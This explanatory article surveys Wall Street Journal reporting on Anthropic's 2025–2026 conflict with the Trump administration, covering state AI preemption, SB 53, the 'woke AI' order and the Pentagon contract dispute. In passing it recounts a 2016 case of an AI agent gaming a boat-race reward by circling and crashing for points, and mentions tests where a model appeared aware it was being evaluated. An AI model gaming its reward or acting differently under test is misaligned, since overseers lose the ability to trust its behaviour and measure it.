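# Amrith Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal reporting on Anthropic and the Trump White House

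## Ramkumar's reporting and the September 2025 profile of Dario Amodei

Amrith Ramkumar covers technology policy for The Wall Street Journal. Since 2025 he has reported on the conflict between the Trump administration and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic was founded by former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to work more narrowly on AI safety. The founders included Dario Amodei, its chief executive. He was born in San Francisco in 1983 and grew up interested almost entirely in math and physics, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025. By November 2026 it was a public company worth about $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

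Amodei's main opponent in the White House was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal "AI czar" who advised Trump on AI and crypto until he left the administration in 2026. Sacks still held roles on government technology advisory bodies that June, according to Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026), and his quarrel with Amodei continued. In August he complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

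Much of the argument is about who should write the rules for AI. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, a strong form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Amodei opposed the moratorium. California went ahead with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve its own interests, for example by burdening its rivals.

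The government can also act without a new law. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier's products from defense work and usually goes to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The dispute also involved export controls, the Commerce Department's rules on which technology may go to foreign countries or foreign users. These were at issue first for computer chips and later for Anthropic's most capable models of 2026, Mythos (which has restricted access) and Fable (the public version with stronger safeguards). Election money was also involved, including money from super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give to candidates.

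### The profile

Ramkumar wrote the profile of Amodei with Berber Jin, a colleague at the Journal. It was published on September 18, 2025 as "The AI CEO Fighting Trump Over the Future of Technology" and also circulated as "A Tech CEO's Lonely Fight Against Trump". The evidence that Amodei was fighting Trump is considerably better than the evidence for the second headline's claim that he was doing so alone.

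The reporters drew on an interview with Amodei, unnamed people and public posts, which deserve different amounts of trust. Anyone can check what a post said and when it was written. The interview shows the position Amodei wanted on record, but it gives only his own account of his motives. Unnamed people can describe how an official reacted in private, which no public record will show, but readers cannot judge how close those people were to the events or what they wanted from the story. Two second-hand accounts, Crouse's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (2025) and Fudzilla's *Anthropic at odds with Trump's AI Tsar* (2025), retell much of the profile's evidence in a few hundred words each and mostly omit the Journal's wording about who provided which information.

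The plainest item is a Facebook post, which doesn't depend on a source's memory. In it, before the 2024 election, Amodei urged people to vote for Kamala Harris and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", in Fudzilla's retelling. The post expressed his personal view, not a company position, and it predates the administration, so it wasn't a response to the administration's actions on AI. A month after the profile, Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) still listed his support for Harris among the reasons Anthropic would struggle in Trump's Washington.

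His treatment of law firms came later and carried some risk for him. In early 2025 Trump signed executive orders against several large firms, revoking security clearances and limiting their access to federal buildings. Other firms settled before Trump issued any order against them. Skadden Arps agreed to $100 million in free legal work, according to NOTUS's *Another Legal Giant Cut a Deal With Trump*. Latham & Watkins and three others promised $125 million each, and in return the administration withdrew letters demanding information about their hiring, according to the Associated Press's *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms* (2025).

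Amodei dropped Skadden, vowing that Anthropic would not work with firms "caving to an assault on the rule of law", and he was distancing the company from Latham for similar reasons. Fudzilla repeats the vow without giving its context, so it is unclear whether he made it to the reporters or inside the company. Amodei made this business decision in response to something Trump did in office, so it is better evidence of a rift than the Facebook post. When Anthropic sued the Defense Department in March 2026, it hired WilmerHale, one of the firms Trump had targeted with an order, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting* (2026) noted. That choice fits the vow, though any company suing the government has practical reasons to want lawyers who have made no deal with it.

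Anthropic hired three officials from the Biden administration, and Crouse, citing the Journal's sources, reports that Sacks saw this as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda. In May 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) had already described a White House meeting at which officials complained about the company's recruitment of Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. That account came from one unnamed person. A third Biden official, Ben Buchanan, was an adviser to Anthropic, so if these are the three officials in the profile, "hires" is slightly loose for Buchanan.

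The hires are thin evidence of Anthropic's politics, because the company also employed people who had worked for Republicans, including the legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel and the lobbyist Mary Croghan. The White House's reaction to the hires matters more, and the unnamed sources turned out to be right about it, because Sacks later made the same complaint in public. In March 2026 he shared a clip of the investor Marc Andreessen claiming that Biden officials had planned not to let AI start-ups exist, and added that Anthropic had since hired the people responsible. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), from a conservative advocacy group, repeats the charge approvingly. It shows that Sacks held the grievance, but not that Andreessen's story about the Biden administration is true.

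Buchanan's case does involve some policy. He was a main architect of the Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule", which restricted sales of advanced chips to Gulf states and other countries. The Trump administration instead chose to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of these chips, reasoning that countries using American technology would not use Chinese technology. Buchanan opposed the deal, according to Albergotti's source. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was more guarded in public. He compared data centers to factories that could one day make either cars or tanks, and said the security of data centers abroad would need a very close look.

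Amodei's objection to chip exports centers on China. The day before the profile appeared, he warned that chips might be the only advantage the United States had over China, according to Axios' *Chips may be "only advantage we have" over China, Amodei says* (2025). In January 2026, as Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, Amodei likened the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported. The rift over chip exports is therefore on the public record and can be documented without inside sources. It also doesn't fit easily into a left-right divide, since Amodei was the one asking for the harder line on China.

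The dinner is the profile's weakest evidence of isolation. In early September 2025 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where several of them praised him, and Amodei was not there. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk were also absent, as Crouse points out, and Huang was not seen as an opponent of the administration's chip policy. Amodei may have declined, had other plans or not been invited. His absence means more as part of a pattern. A month later, Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that he had not attended White House events alongside other technology leaders. But he had spoken with Trump in July at an AI and energy summit in Pennsylvania, and he said the conversation went well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). Anthropic was also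 working with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency at the time of the profile. "Lonely" is a fair description of how openly Amodei disagreed, but it overstates how cut off the company was.

### "Doomers", and Amodei's reply

Sacks fitted the hires and the policy quarrels into a larger theory. In the profile, he places Anthropic among the "AI doomers", a mocking name for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe, and says their regulations would slow progress. He also accuses Amodei of wanting maximum government power.

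He had made the case at more length that spring in a post on X, where he called warnings about AI job losses an "influence operation" whose goal was "Global AI Governance", a power grab by bureaucrats and international institutions. He wrote that its organizers were billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers and that has heavily funded AI safety. His argument was roughly that the warnings are exaggerated, that the people who spread them share funders, that frightened voters will accept government control of computing power, and that Anthropic both issues the warnings and employs the officials who would write the rules.

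Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, quotes the post in full and goes through an episode of *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, that contained similar accusations. Mowshowitz is not neutral, since he believes AI may kill everyone, but several of his objections are factual. Anthropic had never called for a pause in AI development, and a pause would damage or destroy its business. Amodei had written at length about the need to beat China. When California considered an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, Anthropic got it softened but still declined to endorse it, which annoyed the people Sacks took to be its allies. The hosts also suggested that Anthropic raises alarms to raise money, but the warning about jobs came after a funding round had closed.

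Some of what Sacks says has a basis in fact, though. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 25%, a figure illuminem includes in its summary of the profile. In May 2025 he predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a forecast that even Mowshowitz finds too aggressive. He also wants regulation. The word "doomer" fits him if it means someone who assigns a large probability to disaster. But it doesn't follow that he is insincere, or that he belongs to a coordinated campaign for state control. The evidence for those two claims is mostly a list of who knows, funds or hires whom.

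Amodei told the Journal in response that neither "woke" nor opposition to it "has ever had anything to do with what Anthropic is aiming to accomplish". He was denying a cultural agenda, but he didn't address Sacks's other charge, that Anthropic wants more government control over AI than the administration does. He could hardly deny that one, because he had argued for more control in public.

### The order against "woke AI"

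The word "woke" had been part of the dispute since at least the spring of 2025, when the hosts of *All-In* accused Anthropic and others of spreading "woke" values, as Mowshowitz recounts. On July 17, 2025, Ramkumar and Linskey (2025) reported in *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'* that officials were preparing an order to make AI companies with federal contracts politically neutral and unbiased. The order was part of the administration's campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, and its architects were Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI. Ramkumar and Linskey attributed all this to "people familiar with the matter"; the White House did not immediately respond, and its science office declined to comment.

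The main points proved correct within a week. Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (The White House, 2025), on July 23. Axios (2025) also named Sacks and Krishnan as its designers. The order covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. It gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance for agencies and allowed exceptions for national security. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, described the order as the government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behavior of AI.

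The word "intentionally" is important. Models learn from huge quantities of text and sometimes produce false or surprising answers, so, as Ramkumar and Linskey observed, it can be hard to tell what caused an apparent bias. A rule about intent leaves officials room for judgment, which gives a company on bad terms with them reason to worry.

The July story says, without attribution, that Anthropic "could also be seen as more liberal" because of the Biden hires. It attributes to "some of the people" the claim that the company's opposition on chip exports and AI regulation had made it a target for criticism from Sacks and other officials. But none of the story's sources says that Sacks wrote the order with Anthropic in mind.

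Earlier events suggest that the White House's campaign against "woke AI" arose mostly from concerns unrelated to Anthropic. Trump had demanded AI "free from ideological bias" in a January 2025 order, and the House Judiciary Committee began investigating technology companies' efforts to "advance equity" in AI that March, according to The Stack's *Trump White House preps another clamp down on woke AI*. Both came before the May report of White House anger at Anthropic. The episode conservatives kept citing involved Google, whose Gemini image generator drew America's founding fathers as Black and Asian men in 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks and Krishnan had focused on policies to counter such episodes. Ramkumar and Linskey raise the possibility of favoritism, but their example is a company likely to benefit, Musk's xAI, which advertised itself as anti-woke. Musk and Sacks are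 close friends.

There is some evidence on the other side. The *All-In* hosts had linked Anthropic to "woke AI" weeks before the order, though they also blamed many others and their example was Google's images. By October 2025 Sacks had publicly accused Anthropic itself of producing "woke AI", and Amodei had published a long statement that 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* interpreted as a reply. This makes it easy to believe that Sacks would have been glad to see the order used against the company, but it is weak evidence about why he drafted it.

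## The "regulatory capture" charge and the fight over state AI laws

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture grew out of a fight over who should regulate AI. The fight began in spring 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. That June, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described Silicon Valley leaders supporting the measure, while a handful of Republicans derided it as a giveaway to the biggest technology companies.

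Anthropic lobbied against it. Albergotti had reported on the company's opposition in May, and in June Amodei made the case publicly in a New York Times essay that proposed a federal transparency standard instead. In a December 2026 post on X, he wrote that most of Anthropic's work against preemption happened in private, with many unseen efforts behind each newspaper essay. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) printed the post in Chinese translation.

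Amodei (2025) objected to the moratorium on fairly narrow grounds, writing in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that it "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative". He added that he preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. That left him free to accept preemption later if Congress passed a standard he liked.

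### How the moratorium collapsed

Ramkumar covered the defeat in a July 2025 story headlined "How a Bold Plan to Ban State AI Laws Fell Apart—and Divided Trumpworld". MPR News' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025) also attributed the defeat to a split among Republicans. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) cited Journal reporting that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, helped fuel the opposition. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reported that the Heritage Foundation, children's safety groups, and Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the measure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, blamed "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans.

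The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, but the outcome was less certain than that margin suggests. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had agreed on a milder version, with a five-year pause and exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that this version had momentum until Blackburn backed out during the voting session and joined the Democrats. Anthropic was on the winning side, but there is little sign that it decided the outcome, which depended on Republicans who distrusted AI companies in general.

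### What SB 53 requires

With no federal standard expected soon, Anthropic looked to California for regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) described it as the first state law to impose "standardized safety disclosure and governance obligations" on developers of the most advanced models. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale only a few had reached.

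The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company does not need the state's permission to release a model.

Amodei said the law exempts every company below the $500 million threshold, which slightly overstates the exemption. A smaller company that trains a model at that scale must still publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. But the law imposes no requirements on an ordinary startup that builds products on someone else's model.

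Amodei said he backed the bill because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress and most of the leading American labs were in California. He also said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption to protect startups. In his December 2026 post, he wrote that Anthropic had earlier drafted something stronger, which was one of the inputs to SB 53. Lawmakers then had to compromise, he wrote, so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral.

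### The exchange of October 2025

The public quarrel started with a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published in his newsletter on October 13. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade. But with AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

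Clark's imagery rests on an argument about how AI develops. He thinks more computing power will keep producing more capable systems, and he sees no technical barrier ahead. Developers grow these systems more than they design them, so they don't fully understand the result. He pointed to tests in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 sometimes appeared to act as though it knew it was a tool. AI was also starting to write parts of the code used to build its successors. He said he was optimistic about the technology and also "deeply afraid" of it.

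Clark's policy proposals were much milder than his metaphors. He wanted AI companies to listen to labor groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force the companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But a suspicious reader could worry about the passage where he said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that there would surely be one.

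Sacks answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering", and said it was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting startups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing, and that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

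Amodei's statement followed on October 21. He didn't name Sacks, and much of the statement lists common ground between Anthropic and the administration, including a $200 million defense agreement and the company's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic had given that praise in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which also called for strict export controls and transparency standards. Amodei replied that damaging startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also rejected the claim that state laws would give China the lead, arguing that a single law covering only the largest companies was a much smaller danger than the chip sales to China that he already opposed.

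### Testing the charge

Sacks is right only if Anthropic has influenced the rules, the rules burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic, and the company's warnings are a pretext.

Anthropic did influence state AI legislation, and the best evidence comes from Amodei. Besides his account of SB 53, he has described writing several alternative structures himself for SB 1047, the California bill that failed in 2024, along with most of the letter proposing amendments to it. But Anthropic's competitors had influence too, and their objections weakened SB 53. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation also doesn't fit the dates, since more than 20 states had already passed AI legislation by July 2025, according to Axios, before SB 53 became law.

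The burden on rivals is harder to judge. SB 53 clearly covers OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others, which can easily afford to write safety reports. It also covers Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. Large AI companies should have welcomed state rules if those rules protected them from competition.

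A better version of Sacks's argument concerns smaller AI developers and the combined effect of many laws. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with $600 million in revenue needs lawyers and a safety team just as a company a hundred times larger does, and SB 53 required little new of Anthropic, which had been publishing safety protocols for years. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the threshold. The reporter, Maxwell Zeff, named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as startups that might. Each had raised billions of dollars, and all are potential competitors of Anthropic.

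Differences between state laws add to the cost of compliance. An exemption in California doesn't help a startup in a state whose law has none, and TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* counted bills in at least 30 states with differing standards for disclosure, bias and safety. Large companies can best afford to track them all. Anthropic did not write most of those bills, but it helped defeat the moratorium that would have stopped them, so it is fair to criticize its position on these grounds. The case for regulatory capture is still weak, because complying with a disclosure law costs very little compared with the billions needed to train a competitive model, so such a law is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

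The claim of pretext has the least support. In his essay, Clark recalls a blog post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The post described an AI system meant to win a boat race in a video game. The system learned to score more points by driving in circles, crashing and setting itself on fire, and it never finished the race. Amodei said at the time that the boat "explains the safety problem". Anthropic was founded in 2021, so they can't have invented the worry to help it against competitors.

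Sincere people can still benefit from the rules they propose. Amodei wrote in 2026 that he had read public choice economics, which studies how interest groups use government for their own ends, to see whether the charge had merit. He concluded that capture happens in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes almost no sense. He has a stake in the question, but the record on SB 53 mostly supports him.

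The charge returned in another form in 2026, after Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting information from its models to build competing ones. WIRED reported that some researchers saw this as an attempt to get Washington to ban Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many American businesses use these models and might turn to Anthropic if they lost access to them. That July, 25 companies signed a letter supporting open weights, but Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* reported. A ban would burden rivals far more directly than SB 53 does, so a request from Anthropic for one would have been much better evidence of capture.

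### The campaign to win over Trump

The administration tried again to override state AI laws in late 2025, through the annual defense bill. Sacks led the effort with the backing of Republican leaders in Congress. The effort failed in early December, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

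Ramkumar's December story "The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation" covers the lobbying of the president himself and describes Nvidia's Jensen Huang arguing against state regulation to Trump in the Oval Office. Huang made much the same case in public, saying that state-by-state rules "would drag this industry into a halt" and create a national security concern, TechRadar reported. On December 3 he met separately with Trump and with Republican senators, while technology executives were also seeking permission to sell chips to China, according to Fortune (2025). Huang, like Amodei, had a commercial interest in the outcome, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies that state laws would regulate.

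Two days later Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that an executive order was back under consideration. A draft had leaked in November, and its language was close to Sacks's. It dismissed SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk and blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The draft didn't name Anthropic, but most readers could easily have guessed that it meant the company.

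Trump signed the order on December 11. In the signed version, he used Colorado's AI law as his example of a harmful one, saying its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" pushes companies to build ideological bias into their models. He also promised to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws by order, so the Justice Department was to challenge them in court. The department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*.

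The White House also pressured states directly. It sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill on AI transparency and children's safety, and the bill died. In Florida, the House speaker refused to take up a bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, as Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported. The Journal found such lobbying in at least six Republican-controlled states, including Florida, Utah, Tennessee and Louisiana, according to a PYMNTS summary.

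Amodei has named those same four states as places where Anthropic promoted bills stronger than SB 53. So the company and the White House were probably lobbying against each other in the same legislatures, and Amodei believes this is partly why some government departments treated Anthropic with hostility. People with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that the White House gave OpenAI approval to seek state regulation of its own. If they were right, the administration did not object to every state law.

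### Tougher state laws and a federal draft

By mid-2026 Anthropic considered laws like SB 53 too weak. Fernandez told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient safety measures" for the most powerful systems. The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* that the company disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Amodei also says Anthropic played a key role in an Illinois law that he calls the strongest in the country. These rules would apply to Anthropic as strictly as to its largest competitors. But the company wanted only the federal government, not the states, to be able to block a model's release.

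In Congress, meanwhile, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered federal rules for advanced models in exchange for limits on state rules. The act could override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

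On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the AI companies could pay them. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

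This time the criticism came from people who usually want more regulation. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft was much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than existing law did. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. This too is an accusation of capture, but Hashim said Anthropic wanted rules light enough for itself, whereas Sacks had said it wanted rules too heavy for its competitors. The draft supports Hashim's charge more than SB 53 supported Sacks's, because narrow grounds for blocking a release and weaker state laws would both have spared Anthropic trouble.

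Anthropic's explanations changed over time. At first a spokesperson said the bill represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, then posted that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that post in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that people take a circulated bill as what its author is asking for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company also conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

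By December Amodei was calling the draft a quick attempt that his staff should not have packaged as a complete bill. He wrote that its preemption was too broad and that he had not read it himself. This account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first statement. He did defend one disputed feature, the requirement that the government justify blocking a model through a process such as a court case. He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion may grow careless and approve too much, while one that must explain itself to a judge has to be rigorous. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the draft's grounds for acting were too narrow, because even a rigorous agency couldn't block a model whose danger was serious but not yet imminent.

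The draft was more consistent with Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium than the uproar suggested. In 2025 Amodei objected to overriding state laws without replacing them, and he said he preferred one federal approach. The 2026 draft did offer a replacement, even if a weak one. His position changed more in December 2026, when he wrote that federal law should act mainly as a floor, which states could exceed. That would permit the patchwork of state laws he had said he wanted to avoid. He maintains that the company's positions have been consistent, but on this point he has moved toward the states. One likely reason is that Anthropic had by then found several states willing to pass stronger rules than Congress would.

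## Contracts, blacklisting and control over model releases

While Congress and the states argued over new AI laws, the Trump administration used existing powers against Anthropic in 2026: a military contract, two procurement laws and export controls. It also opposed the company's plan to give more organizations access to Mythos.

### Two limits on military use

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the conflict. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the relationship, and in it Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the Pentagon's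 work.

The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that attack without a person deciding). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

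In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

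Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. Ramkumar, Heather Somerville and Keach Hagey profiled Michael in the Journal that March.

Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI could make a program possible that was lawful only because lawmakers had not imagined software able to read everything the government collects. He defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. One proposed compromise would have kept Claude in remote data centers and out of the weapons themselves. Anthropic rejected it because a remote data center can control a drone over a network, The Decoder reported.

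Pentagon officials replied that they had to obey the law whatever a supplier's terms were. One said in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception". Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had a practical reason to object, since a commander under attack can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

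Both positions have drawbacks. Allowing "all lawful uses" lets the government's own lawyers decide, often in secret, what the law permits. Anthropic's limits let a private company set rules for the military that Congress has not passed. The simplest solution was for the Pentagon to use another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because competitors were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

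### The question to Palantir

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military carried out the raid with Palantir, a data-analysis company whose products use Claude. Later, a senior Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how Claude had been used. The Journal first reported this, according to Pirate Wires, which interviewed Michael. He called the episode the real "trigger point" in the talks and said Anthropic was trying to get classified information. It was also a "whoa moment" for defense leaders, who saw how much they depended on Anthropic and what losing access would mean, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026).

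Semafor reported that a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon, but an Anthropic spokesman denied that the company had expressed concern. That denial is awkward for Anthropic because the company put news reports into the court record that described it as raising concerns with Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

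Lin found that the government's evidence didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability or about the raid's legality or morality. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. The evidence supports Michael's claim that the question alarmed officials, but it doesn't show that Anthropic threatened to withdraw Claude during an operation.

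### The February deadline

Ramkumar discussed the dispute in a podcast interview on February 23, while the two sides were still negotiating. Amodei met Hegseth the next day. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses".

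Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a designation would mean Anthropic was too dangerous for military systems, while using the Act would imply that Claude was too important to lose.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael replied on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted personal control of the military.

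At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic "woke", a word he had also used in his 2025 order on government AI, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and several other agencies were ending their use of Claude.

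Michael was still on the phone with Anthropic when Hegseth posted. According to one unnamed person cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael was suggesting that the company allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans. If that person was right, surveillance was still unresolved in the last minutes of the talks, despite what the Pentagon had told Semafor.

Even then, the negotiations continued. On March 2 Michael signed a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", but on March 4, the day the company received its formal notice, he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

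In his memo, Michael blamed the failure on Anthropic, accusing the company of insisting on limits beyond the law, asking for an approval role in operations and using the talks for publicity. He told Pirate Wires that he had come to see the press coverage as an "info op". In a message to employees that The Information published, Amodei said he thought the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, and Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

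Distrust probably did more to end the talks than the remaining disagreement over wording. If Michael's email of March 4 was sincere, the two sides were not far apart on the wording by the end. Anthropic's refusal of the clause still mattered, since Hegseth had made the clause a condition for all AI suppliers.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Challenges under one law go to a federal trial court, in this case Lin's in California. Congress assigned challenges under the other to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

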